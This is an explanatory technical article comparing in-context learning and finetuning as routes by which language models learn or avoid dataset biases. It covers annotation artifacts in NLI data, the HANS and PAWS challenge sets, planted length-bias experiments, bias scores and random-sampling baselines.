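# In-context learning and finetuning compared as ways a language model picks up or avoids dataset bias

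## Dataset bias and the two ways a model learns from examples

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. People often adapt one to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, by giving it labelled examples. In-context learning means learning from examples in the prompt, the text the model processes before it answers. Finetuning instead trains the model on the examples, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output.

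Labelled examples contain patterns besides the one that defines the task. If the favourable reviews in a small sample happen to be the long ones, a model can label every review correctly by length alone, and nothing in the sample rules out length as the intended rule.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true. SNLI, a dataset of roughly 550,000 such pairs, includes the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For this premise, crowd workers wrote the entailment "There are at least three people on a loading dock", a neutral hypothesis in which the woman sells the sticks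 "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The contradiction contains the word "not". Negation is common in SNLI's contradictions, so a model can label this pair correctly from one word of the hypothesis, without using the premise. The link between negation and the contradiction label is a **dataset bias**, a correlation between an input feature and the label that holds in the examples but is not part of the task. Negation is the **spurious feature**, and a model that has learned to predict contradiction from it has learned a **shortcut**.

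A bias in a dataset can lead a model to learn a shortcut, but not every model trained on that data necessarily does. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat dataset biases as shortcut opportunities and define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Their standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Test photographs from the same source as the training photographs will not expose the problem, because they also show cows on grass.

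Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Schoch and Ji (2025) note in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that length is real evidence about who wrote a text, then test it as a spurious cue in prompts and in finetuning data.

### Annotation artifacts

The biases in NLI data come largely from the way people produced it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the patterns that crowd workers leave when they write many hypotheses quickly "annotation artifacts". Workers made entailments by swapping a specific word for a general one ("dog" becomes "animal"), neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause, and contradictions by negating. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns. SNLI's guidelines gave "animals outdoors" as an entailment of two dogs in a field, and both "animals"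 and "outdoors" became markers of entailment in the dataset.

To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not perform inference without the premises, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored between 52% and 54% against a baseline of about 35%.

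Hypothesis length was one of the cues. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Entailments are probably shorter because workers wrote some of them by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length also predicts the label in MultiNLI, though less strongly.

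Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a different network. Their model, which did not see the premise, scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for systems that also saw the premise was 80.6%. It did not beat the baseline on the other four, so artifacts are common but not universal.

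A premise-blind classifier proves that a model can exploit artifacts in the dataset, but not that a model given the premise does so. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong, and ran three strong NLI models of the time on both. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. That gap suggests heavy use of the artifacts, but it could also arise because items without a giveaway word are harder in other ways.

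### HANS and PAWS

A challenge set avoids this difficulty by testing a model on examples where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that relies on the shortcut fails predictably. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set built to catch models that predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

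HANS has 30,000 items made from templates, 10,000 for each of three related rules of thumb. The rules are that a premise entails any sentence built from its words, any unbroken stretch of its words, and any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. Each rule gives the right answer for only half of its items. Training on MNLI does little to discourage such rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, and 133 of those 261 contain a negation that a model could treat as a separate cue.

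They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a widely used pretrained network. All four labelled nearly every item correctly where the rule works. Where it fails, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would give 50%. A recent rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) shows how an average can hide this failure. A finetuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS overall, which looks like guessing, but it scored 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap misleads.

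*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It starts from pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Such pairs are scarce in ordinary data. In a corpus of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 had identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases.

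Zhang and colleagues made more pairs by swapping words of the same type within a sentence and keeping the results a language model rated as fluent. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they added true paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the finished PAWS dataset has 108,463 pairs. BERT finetuned on the Quora data scored over 90% on Quora's own test pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85%, so the model could learn to use word order when its training examples required it.

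### In-context learning and finetuning

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a formal definition of the prompt-based route. Let x be the test input and Y the set of possible answers. The prompt supplies a context

C = { I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₖ, yₖ) }

where I is an optional instruction and each s(xᵢ, yᵢ) is a **demonstration**, an input written out together with its label. The model M scores every candidate answer with a function f, and the prediction is the answer with the highest score:

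ŷ = argmax over y in Y of f_M(y, C, x)

For NLI with k = 16, the prompt would contain an instruction to choose among the three labels, sixteen labelled pairs, and a final unlabelled pair. With **in-context learning**, M adapts to the task from this context alone. Its weights stay frozen, so deleting the demonstrations removes their influence.

**Finetuning** adapts the model by updating its weights on labelled examples. Starting from the pretrained weights Φ₀, the training algorithm computes, for each batch of examples, how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct outputs, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. After many repetitions the weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The examples are no longer needed at test time, and whatever the model learned from them affects how it handles every later input. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*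 (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares finetuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

In full finetuning, ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights. For GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, that means 175 billion numbers for each new task. **LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a small addition to it:

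W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and m columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or m. Training changes only A and B, and a constant factor scales their product BA. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins training with its original behaviour.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 256 in the full matrix.

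Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. A rule such as "long hypothesis, therefore neutral" is probably simpler than the tasks they trained GPT-3 on, so low rank alone is a weak reason to expect that a model won't learn the rule.

### The argument that prompting avoids the bias

The early evidence on artifacts and challenge sets came from models trained on the biased data, so weight updates were an obvious possible cause. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the capacity of the model and the narrowness of its training data. Finetuning trains a very large model on a very narrow dataset. Few-shot prompting, their term for in-context learning with typically 10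 to 100 demonstrations, changes no weights. They listed a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution" among its advantages.

Brown and colleagues claimed only that the risk was lower. They noted that correlations found broadly in the pretraining text could mislead the model even when the prompt contained no demonstrations. They also left finetuning GPT-3 to future work, so they did not test both in-context learning and finetuning on the same model.

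The argument is incomplete because, in the definition of in-context learning, the context C is an input to the function f. Freezing the weights fixes f, but a skewed set of demonstrations in C can still change the answer.

Two years later, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) restated the argument and reported a test of it on HANS with a 530-billion-parameter model. Each HANS item belongs to one of 30 grammatical constructions. When the demonstrations could share the test item's construction, accuracy rose substantially as their number grew. When they came only from other constructions, adding more tended to lower accuracy, except in the largest and best-trained models. The mix of labels also mattered. With two demonstrations, showing only entailments raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, because it offset a preference for one label that the model had before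 it saw any examples of the task. The researchers concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve the problem of overfitting to narrow data.

That result shows that prompted models are sensitive to which examples they get, but not that they pick up a spurious feature from them, since nobody had deliberately put one in the examples.

Prompted models can also rely on shortcuts they didn't learn from demonstrations. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave large language models an instruction, no demonstrations, and NLI items with all the nouns deleted, then measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. (A model that falls from 90% to 70% on a three-label task keeps about 65% of it.) Every system that answered directly, including finetuned networks, kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses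 to fool strong models. The one model that reasoned before answering kept similar shares on both.

The MNLI result could have come from memorised test items, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new ones, mostly from recent Wikipedia text. When words were deleted from the items, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written without its cues. The advantage reversed when the deleted words were function words, such as negations, which carry the cues. The models must have learned the association between cues and labels in earlier training.

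The belief that prompting is safer still persists. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, list it among the reasons for in-context learning's popularity but criticize the comparisons behind it. In newer work on generalization, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly than finetuning from the same data. Ghosh and colleagues, using artificial languages, found that finetuning did better on test strings from the training language and that the two methods did equally well on other languages. Neither result shows which method is safer when the pattern in the examples is accidental, and a model that learns more from its examples may also learn the accidental pattern.

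A short prompt can easily contain accidental correlations between a label and an irrelevant feature, such as length. With four demonstrations, two per label, the two longest inputs will share a label by chance one time in three. In-context learning and finetuning also differ in how a user can fix a bias, since rewriting a prompt takes minutes but a finetuned model has to be retrained or otherwise corrected.

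Comparing the two routes therefore means answering three questions. Does the model learn a bias in its examples through each route? How can an experimenter tell, given that the shortcut and the real task give the same answer on most ordinary test items? Does the shortcut come from the examples, the pretraining, or the model's tendency to favor certain features in any data?

McCoy and colleagues had already found evidence with HANS that bias can come from both the model and its training data. A model built around parse trees did better on some of the misleading items than two others trained on the same MNLI data, which suggests that the model's design matters. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, although other tests indicated that it could tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues attributed this failure largely to the training examples.

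## Planting a length bias and measuring whether the model absorbed it

An experimenter can test whether a model learns a bias from its examples by choosing or editing them to contain one. Length is convenient for such a **planted bias** because selecting examples by length doesn't change their words or labels. Schoch and Ji planted length biases in seven datasets and used the same selection rule for both in-context learning and finetuning.

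### Sampling from the tails

Their method draws examples from the two ends, or tails, of each label's length distribution. It needs a task with two labels, here True and False:

1. Count the words in every training input and sort the inputs by length, separately for each label.
2. For a prompt with k demonstrations, take the k/2 shortest True inputs and the k/2 longest False inputs.
3. Run the model on a separate validation set with these demonstrations in the prompt.
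4. Repeat with the lengths reversed, so that the True inputs are the long ones.

In most experiments k is 16, which gives eight demonstrations per label. For finetuning, Schoch and Ji used 200 examples, 100 from each tail. They counted words with a standard language-processing toolkit instead of each model's own tokenizer, so the same inputs are classed as long for every model.

With 16 demonstrations from HANS, the True inputs average 13 words and the False inputs 27. In RTE, an inference dataset built from news and Wikipedia text, the averages are about 20 and 217. These counts include the prompt template, such as "True or false?", which is the same for every input in a dataset and doesn't affect the gap. The validation inputs, which were not selected by length, hardly differ between the two labels, averaging 20.5 and 21.0 words in HANS and 63 and 65 in RTE.

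Reversing which label has the longer inputs also changes the size of the length gap. In QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the gap is about 160 words when the False inputs are long and 343 when the True inputs are long. The gap also depends on the number of demonstrations, k, because a larger sample includes less extreme lengths. In RTE, it shrinks from 260 words with two demonstrations to 180 with 32. An experiment that adds demonstrations therefore also weakens the length cue, except in HANS, where the average lengths are the same at every k.

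### What else differs between the tails

Schoch and Ji chose the tails of the length distribution because this makes the length gap between the labels as large as possible, which they call a "worst-case scenario". If a model learns nothing from a gap this wide, it probably won't learn from the smaller gaps that arise by accident. But very short and very long inputs also differ in ways other than length, and the model may learn from those differences instead.

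HANS shows the problem clearly because each sentence's template largely determines its length. The shortest True inputs average exactly 13 words whether the prompt has one of them or sixteen, so all sixteen must be 13 words long. Among the templates that McCoy and colleagues list, the shortest with the label True is an adverb followed by a brief clause, as in "Certainly the lawyers resigned", which entails "The lawyers resigned". The shortest with the label False are two words longer, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned" paired with "The scientist resigned". The planted sets have the same two-word gap, since their shortest False inputs have 15 words.

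The eight short True demonstrations from HANS probably all begin with an adverb like "certainly". A model could learn that an opening adverb means True without using length. Its accuracy would still change with length, because the sentences with an opening adverb include the shortest ones.

The problem in QNLI is instead a few outliers. When the True inputs are the long ones, the four longest average 445 words, while the next four average about 272. The four longest are so close in length that they may well pair the same passage with different questions. If so, half of the long demonstrations share a topic as well as a length.

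An extreme length gap also leaves most test inputs between the two example lengths. If a model shown RTE inputs of about 20 and 217 words separated short from long at the midpoint, 118 words, it would treat most of the validation set as short. A model that compared lengths by ratio would put the dividing line near 66 words, close to the average input. The widest gap in the examples therefore may not produce the largest measured effect.

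### A milder version

To plant a weaker bias, Schoch and Ji kept k at 16 but drew the demonstrations from a larger share of each label's inputs. For example, they sampled eight False inputs from a pool of the longest ones instead of taking the eight longest, and they did the same with the shortest True inputs.

Schoch and Ji give the sizes of these pools as 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75% of a label's inputs, but the lengths they report fit 25%, 50% and 75%. PAWS-X, whose English part contains PAWS sentence pairs made from Wikipedia text, allows a direct check. The True inputs in the smallest short pool average 44.61 words, and those in the largest long pool average 63.46. If the pools are the shortest 25% and the longest 75%, together they make up the whole label, and their weighted average should equal the label's overall average:

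0.25 × 44.61 + 0.75 × 63.46 ≈ 58.7

The average for True inputs in the validation set is 58.63. The two middle pools, taken as halves, also average 58.7.

The dataset sizes also suggest that the 0.25% figure is a mistake. WNLI, a set of reading-comprehension items about ambiguous pronouns, has 635 training examples, or roughly 318 per label. A pool of 0.25% would hold less than one example, and the method needs eight. The mistake may come from mixing units, since Schoch and Ji place the original tail samples at 0.03 on the same scale. For PAWS-X, that figure is correct as a percentage, since eight demonstrations are about 0.03% of a label's inputs.

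The experiment tests a much weaker bias at the larger percentages, because a pool of the longest 75% leaves out only the shortest quarter of inputs, while a pool of the longest 0.25% would contain only extreme ones. The table gives the difference in average length between the labels, in words, when the True inputs are short and the False inputs are long. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and MRPC consists of sentence pairs from online news that may or may not be paraphrases of each other.

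| Dataset | 8 most extreme per label | 25% pools | 50% pools | 75% pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 197 | 90 | 51 | 30 |
| QNLI | 160 | 35 | 21 | 11 |
| WNLI | 62 | 31 | 19 | 9 |
| PAWS-X | 55 | 28 | 18 | 9 |
| MRPC | 51 | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| HANS | 14 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Schoch and Ji describe the smallest HANS gap as about three tokens. Their averages give a gap of 2.3 words in this arrangement and 1.6 in the reverse one. These averages cover whole pools, so the gap in a single prompt, with eight examples drawn per label, can be larger or smaller.

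In a small dataset, finetuning on 200 examples, 100 per label, means including many that are far from the extremes of length. In WNLI, 100 examples are nearly a third of a label, so the average length gap in the finetuning data must be below the 31 words of the 25% pools. The 16 demonstrations in a prompt have twice that gap. In HANS, 100 examples are less than 1% of a label, so the difference matters much less.

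### Accuracy by length and label

After planting the bias, Schoch and Ji sort the validation set by length and divide it into six equal-sized bins. They compute accuracy for each label within each bin. A model that has learned "short means True" will do well on short True inputs and badly on long True inputs, and its accuracy on False inputs will rise with length.

This works without a specially written challenge set because length predicts the label in the chosen examples but barely predicts it in the validation data. In PAWS-X, True and False validation inputs have the same average length. Short False inputs and long True inputs are therefore common in the validation data, and a model that relies on length will get them wrong.

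Overall accuracy can miss the effect completely. Suppose that a model has seen short True examples and long False ones, and that its results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Shortest bin | Longest bin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on True | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Accuracy on False | 0.45 | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| Average of the two | 0.675 | 0.70 | +0.025 |

The model has lost 35 points of accuracy on one label and gained 40 on the other, so the average hardly moves and length appears to make no difference. Schoch and Ji report the sum of the two accuracies, which would hide the effect in the same way, but their charts also show each label's share of the sum. Computing accuracy per label also prevents a bin that happens to contain more True inputs than False ones from distorting the result.

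### The bias score

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, reduce such a pattern to one number. They studied whether models link a subject, such as food in restaurant reviews, to a favourable or unfavourable label. For each label i, they take the model's accuracy on inputs that have the feature and subtract its accuracy on inputs that lack it:

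Δᵢ = accuracy on label i with the feature − accuracy on label i without it

If the model ignores the feature, Δᵢ should be about zero for both labels. If it treats the feature as a sign of label 1, it will get more label-1 inputs right when the feature is present and more label-0 inputs wrong, so Δ₁ will be positive and Δ₀ negative. The **bias score** for a task with two labels is the difference:

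Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

A positive score means the feature pushes predictions towards label 1, and a negative score means it pushes them towards label 0. Zhou and colleagues report the score in percentage points. For tasks with more than two labels, they average the difference over all pairs of labels.

Length is a matter of degree, so applying the score to it requires a choice of which inputs have the feature. The simplest choice is to count the longest bin as having it and the shortest bin as lacking it. If False, the label with long examples, is label 1, the invented results give

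Δ₁ = 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40

Δ₀ = 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35

Bias@C = 0.40 − (−0.35) = 0.75

A model that judged these two bins by length alone would score 2, because its accuracy would rise from 0 to 1 on one label and fall from 1 to 0 on the other.

The score can be large even when accuracy barely changes. In one film-review experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the score for mentions of music was 12.07 points, but accuracy with and without such mentions differed by less than 3 points.

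Subtracting Δ₀ also removes effects unrelated to a shortcut. For example, long inputs might be harder regardless of label. If accuracy on both labels were 10 points lower in the longest bin, Δ₁ and Δ₀ would both be −0.10 and the score would be zero. McCoy and colleagues saw a general length effect when they added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data. Accuracy on a separate set of comparative sentences rose dramatically for short sentences but only modestly for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey Schoch and Ji (2025) published after their length experiments, says that the effect of input length on in-context learning remains poorly understood. A measure that does not depend on that effect is therefore useful.

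A constant leaning towards one label mostly cancels too, because it raises accuracy on that label in short and long inputs alike. The survey also describes a similarly named measure, BiasScore, which detects this leaning by comparing how often a model predicts each label with an even split. A model that always answered True would be as far from even as possible on BiasScore but have a Bias@C of zero. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a separate problem, the biases that arise when the candidate answers themselves differ in length.

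The subtraction does not remove a prior preference that links length to a label, such as a tendency the model might have to answer True to long inputs before it sees any examples. The reversed arrangement helps separate this preference from the learned shortcut. Suppose True is label 1 throughout, and the score is 0.75 when the True examples are long and −0.45 when they are short (again invented numbers). If the prior preference and the learned shortcut simply add up, the learned part is half the difference between the scores, 0.60, and the prior preference is half their sum, 0.15. This is only approximate, since accuracy cannot go above 1 and the two planted sets rarely have equal gaps. Running the model on randomly chosen examples gives a more direct estimate of the preference.

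### Noise in small bins

Six bins and two labels divide the validation set into twelve cells, and in a small dataset each cell holds very few inputs. If a model's true accuracy in a cell is p and the cell has n inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured and the true value, and it is largest when p is 0.5. The bias score combines four cells, so its standard error is about twice that of one cell. The table uses p = 0.5 and assumes that the two labels are equally common in every bin.

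| Dataset | Validation inputs | Inputs per cell | Standard error per cell | Standard error of the bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 71 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| RTE | 277 | 23 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| MRPC | 408 | 34 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 73 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| PAWS-X | 2,000 | 167 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| QNLI | 5,460 | 455 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In WNLI, one more correct answer raises a cell's accuracy by about 17 points. The invented score of 0.75 would be only about two standard errors from zero in WNLI, but more than nine in PAWS-X. Comparing the shorter half of the validation set with the longer half would cut the standard error for WNLI to about 0.24, but would also reduce the difference in length between the two groups. A steady rise or fall across all six bins is better evidence than a difference between the first and last bins, which uses only a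 third of the data.

Schoch and Ji's error bars do not cover this kind of noise. Each result is the mean of four trials, run to reduce the influence of example order, and the bars show the standard deviation across trials. All four trials use the same validation inputs, so if the six inputs in a WNLI cell happen to be easy, the bars can be short even though the estimate is poor. The bars also capture little of the variation from the choice of examples, because tail sampling picks the same inputs each time, except when lengths tie.

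HANS has enough inputs, but its 30,000 inputs are not independent tests of length, because a length bin contains more of some grammatical constructions than of others. Accuracy can vary widely between constructions. When McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on items where the hypothesis does not follow, it got none of the passives right but half of the items like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", paired with "The senators ran". With this many inputs, a 20-point difference between two HANS bins is almost certainly real, but it may come from the constructions in those bins rather than their length.

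## What the random-sampling baseline controls for

The bias score of a model that has seen length-biased examples does not come from those examples alone. Part of it may come from the validation inputs, or from a preference the model already had. To show what happens without the planted bias, Schoch and Ji reran both the prompted and the finetuned arm with examples drawn at random. This **random-sampling baseline** uses the same model, prompt template, number of examples and validation inputs as the biased run. They chart the runs separately, but with a bias score the comparison becomes a subtraction:

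absorbed bias = score of the biased run − score of the random run

In the invented example where True is label 1, the model scored 0.75 after seeing long True examples and −0.45 after seeing examples with the lengths reversed. If it scores 0.14 after random examples, the planted sets shifted its score by 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61 and −0.45 − 0.14 = −0.59, about equally far in opposite directions. The planted runs alone could not have shown this, because a random score of 0.40 would have made the shifts 0.35 and −0.85, which are unequal but have the same average size.

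### What the subtraction removes

An input's difficulty can depend on its length and label together. In RTE, the one sentence that supports the hypothesis may be hard to find in a long True passage, while a long False passage has no such sentence. Accuracy would then fall with length only for True inputs, and the bias score would be negative even if the model didn't use length to predict the label.

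The random run uses the same validation inputs, so this difficulty affects both scores and cancels in their difference. Some of the noise from small bins also cancels if the model tends to get the same inputs wrong in both runs. If its errors in the two runs were unrelated, the difference would be about 1.4 times as noisy as either score.

A prior preference that links length to a label also cancels, because the model should still have it after random examples.

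The mere presence of examples also changes a model's answers. Demonstrations show the format and the permitted labels, and finetuning changes the weights whatever the examples contain. In a comparison with a run that had no examples, all of these changes would look like effects of length. *Meta-Sel* (2026), which compares methods for choosing demonstrations, uses random selection as a reference for a similar reason, to separate the effect of having demonstrations from the effect of how they were chosen. Demonstrations can help or hurt. In *TraceLLM* (2026), which tests language models on tracing links between software requirements, some random sets of demonstrations did better than a prompt without any, and others did worse.

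The subtraction assumes that these effects are additive, which fails when accuracy is near its limit. A model that gets 95% of long True inputs right with randomly sampled examples can gain at most 5 points on those inputs from a planted bias, however well it has learned the rule.

### What the subtraction leaves in

The 0.61 measures the effect of choosing examples by length, which includes more than the effect of length itself, because very short or very long inputs are also unusual in other ways. For example, the shortest SST-2 examples average 10 words, but most of those words are the prompt's question about whether the sentence is positive or negative, which leaves only one or two words of film review.

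Unusual demonstrations can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of film-review sentences, for example changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. When they replaced all 32 demonstrations in a prompt with such sentences, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did much less damage. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were hardly affected, but the models in the length experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, so they may be vulnerable.

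A loss of accuracy that is equal for all lengths and labels would cancel in the bias score, but the loss is unlikely to be equal here. If every True example is a two-word fragment, the model may misjudge a long True review because it resembles none of them in wording or structure. Subtracting the random run's score does not remove this problem, because that run contains more varied True examples. Subtraction also does not remove the effect of content that varies with length, such as the opening adverbs that probably mark the short True demonstrations in HANS.

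A bias already present in the pool of training examples causes a different error, because random draws reproduce it. The averages from the milder length experiment imply that overall input length differs between labels by about two words or less in six of the seven datasets, but in MRPC the False inputs are about 3.7 words longer than the True ones. Whatever a model learns from that gap becomes part of its random-run score, so subtracting the score makes a planted bias in the same direction look smaller and one in the opposite direction look larger. The error would probably be greater in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to be long.

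The random run's own score is therefore worth reporting as an estimate of how biased a model would be after ordinary use of the dataset. For many users, this is the more practical question.

Random examples also resemble the pool they are drawn from, which may differ from the test data. With the prompt template, SST-2's training inputs average 18 to 19 words and its validation inputs average 28 to 29. Even a random SST-2 prompt therefore consists mostly of examples shorter than the typical test input.

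### Chance imbalance in small random draws

A small random sample usually has some length gap between the labels. Let σ be the standard deviation of length within each label, a measure of how widely the lengths vary. If a prompt has k demonstrations, half for each label, the gap between the two average lengths has a standard deviation of

√(σ²/(k/2) + σ²/(k/2)) = 2σ/√k

For RTE, the published pool averages imply that the four quarters of the True inputs, from shortest to longest, average about 33, 47, 59 and 125 words, so σ is at least 35 words. The table compares the gaps that Schoch and Ji report for random RTE examples with the gaps this formula predicts for σ = 35. Their figures combine the examples from four trials, which halves the expected gap.

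| Examples (k) | Reported gap, four trials pooled | Typical gap, four trials pooled | Typical gap, one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0 | 25 | 49 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 17 | 35 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 12 | 25 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 9 | 17 |
| 24 | 6.9 | 7 | 14 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 200 | – | 2 | 5 |

The reported gaps fall unevenly because each is one chance outcome. The last column matters most because the model sees one prompt at a time. The pooled gap at k = 16 is 3.5 words, but a single random prompt of that size would typically have a gap of about 17 words, more than half of the 30-word gap in the mildest planted RTE bias.

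The random-sampling baseline is less noisy for finetuning than for in-context learning. With 200 finetuning examples, the typical chance gap is smaller than in a 16-example prompt by a factor of √(200/16), or about 3.5. Matching that precision with 16-example prompts would take the average of 12 or 13 random draws, and Schoch and Ji ran four. If the model reacts equally to gaps in either direction, averaging helps because chance gaps favour neither label in the long run.

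The random prompts also differ from the biased ones in label balance. Tail sampling always takes half its examples from each label, but the random draws evidently did not. For MRPC at k = 2, the reported average length of False examples is 57.29 words, which is 401/7 rounded. Seven of the eight demonstrations across the four trials must therefore have been False, so three of the four prompts contained only False examples. The same reasoning gives 11 False examples out of 16 at k = 4 and 23 out of 32 at k = 8.

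Prompts with only one label can make a baseline useless. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models on items with one label after showing them eight demonstrations that all had the other. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% with balanced labels. For Qwen3-8B, a single demonstration with the correct label raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a bias score of zero, so such a run would hide any preference about length that the model already had.

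Larger prompts rarely show only one label. If the pool has two labels in equal numbers, half of all two-example prompts will show only one label, but only about one in 33,000 of the 16-example prompts will. Smaller imbalances remain common, since only one 16-example prompt in five will have exactly eight examples of each label. Drawing an equal number of examples at random from each label avoids any imbalance.

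### Label and order effects

Label counts matter because prompted models tend to repeat the labels in their prompts. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes three biases in GPT-3. **Majority-label bias** favours the most frequent label in the prompt. **Recency bias** favours labels near the end, and it can be stronger than majority-label bias. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of test reviews negative. **Common-token bias** favours words that were common in pretraining. In a balanced topic-classification task, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

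The order of the examples alone can change the results a great deal. Rearranging one set of four film reviews moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases are usually a simple shift towards one answer. A constant shift mostly cancels out in the bias score, but it can change the score when the model's predictions are less confident for inputs of some lengths. Suppose the predictions are confident for short inputs and uncertain for long ones. A shift towards True might then raise accuracy on long True inputs by 10 points, lower it on long False inputs by 10 points, and change nothing for short inputs. The bias score would rise by 0.20, although the model had learned nothing about length.

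Whether the baseline removes a shift towards one label depends on where the shift comes from. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates biases from the demonstrations, such as majority-label and recency bias, from those inherent in the model, such as common-token bias. An inherent bias should affect the biased and random runs alike, so it cancels out when they are compared, but a bias from the demonstrations cancels only if both runs have the same label counts and label order. If an experimenter lists all the short True examples first and the long False ones last, recency bias will favour False in that run but not in a randomly ordered one.

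Later papers add to the list. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a classification of label bias into vanilla, context and domain types, and notes that resistance to skewed label counts varies widely between models and tasks. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) examines where the whole block of demonstrations is placed in the prompt. Both runs should also use the same placement.

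Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by replacing the test input with "N/A", which should give no reason to prefer either label. After two film-review demonstrations, one for each label, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses random words from the task's own texts instead. Random words could also test for a length preference. If strings of 20 and 200 random words get different predictions, the difference probably comes from their length.

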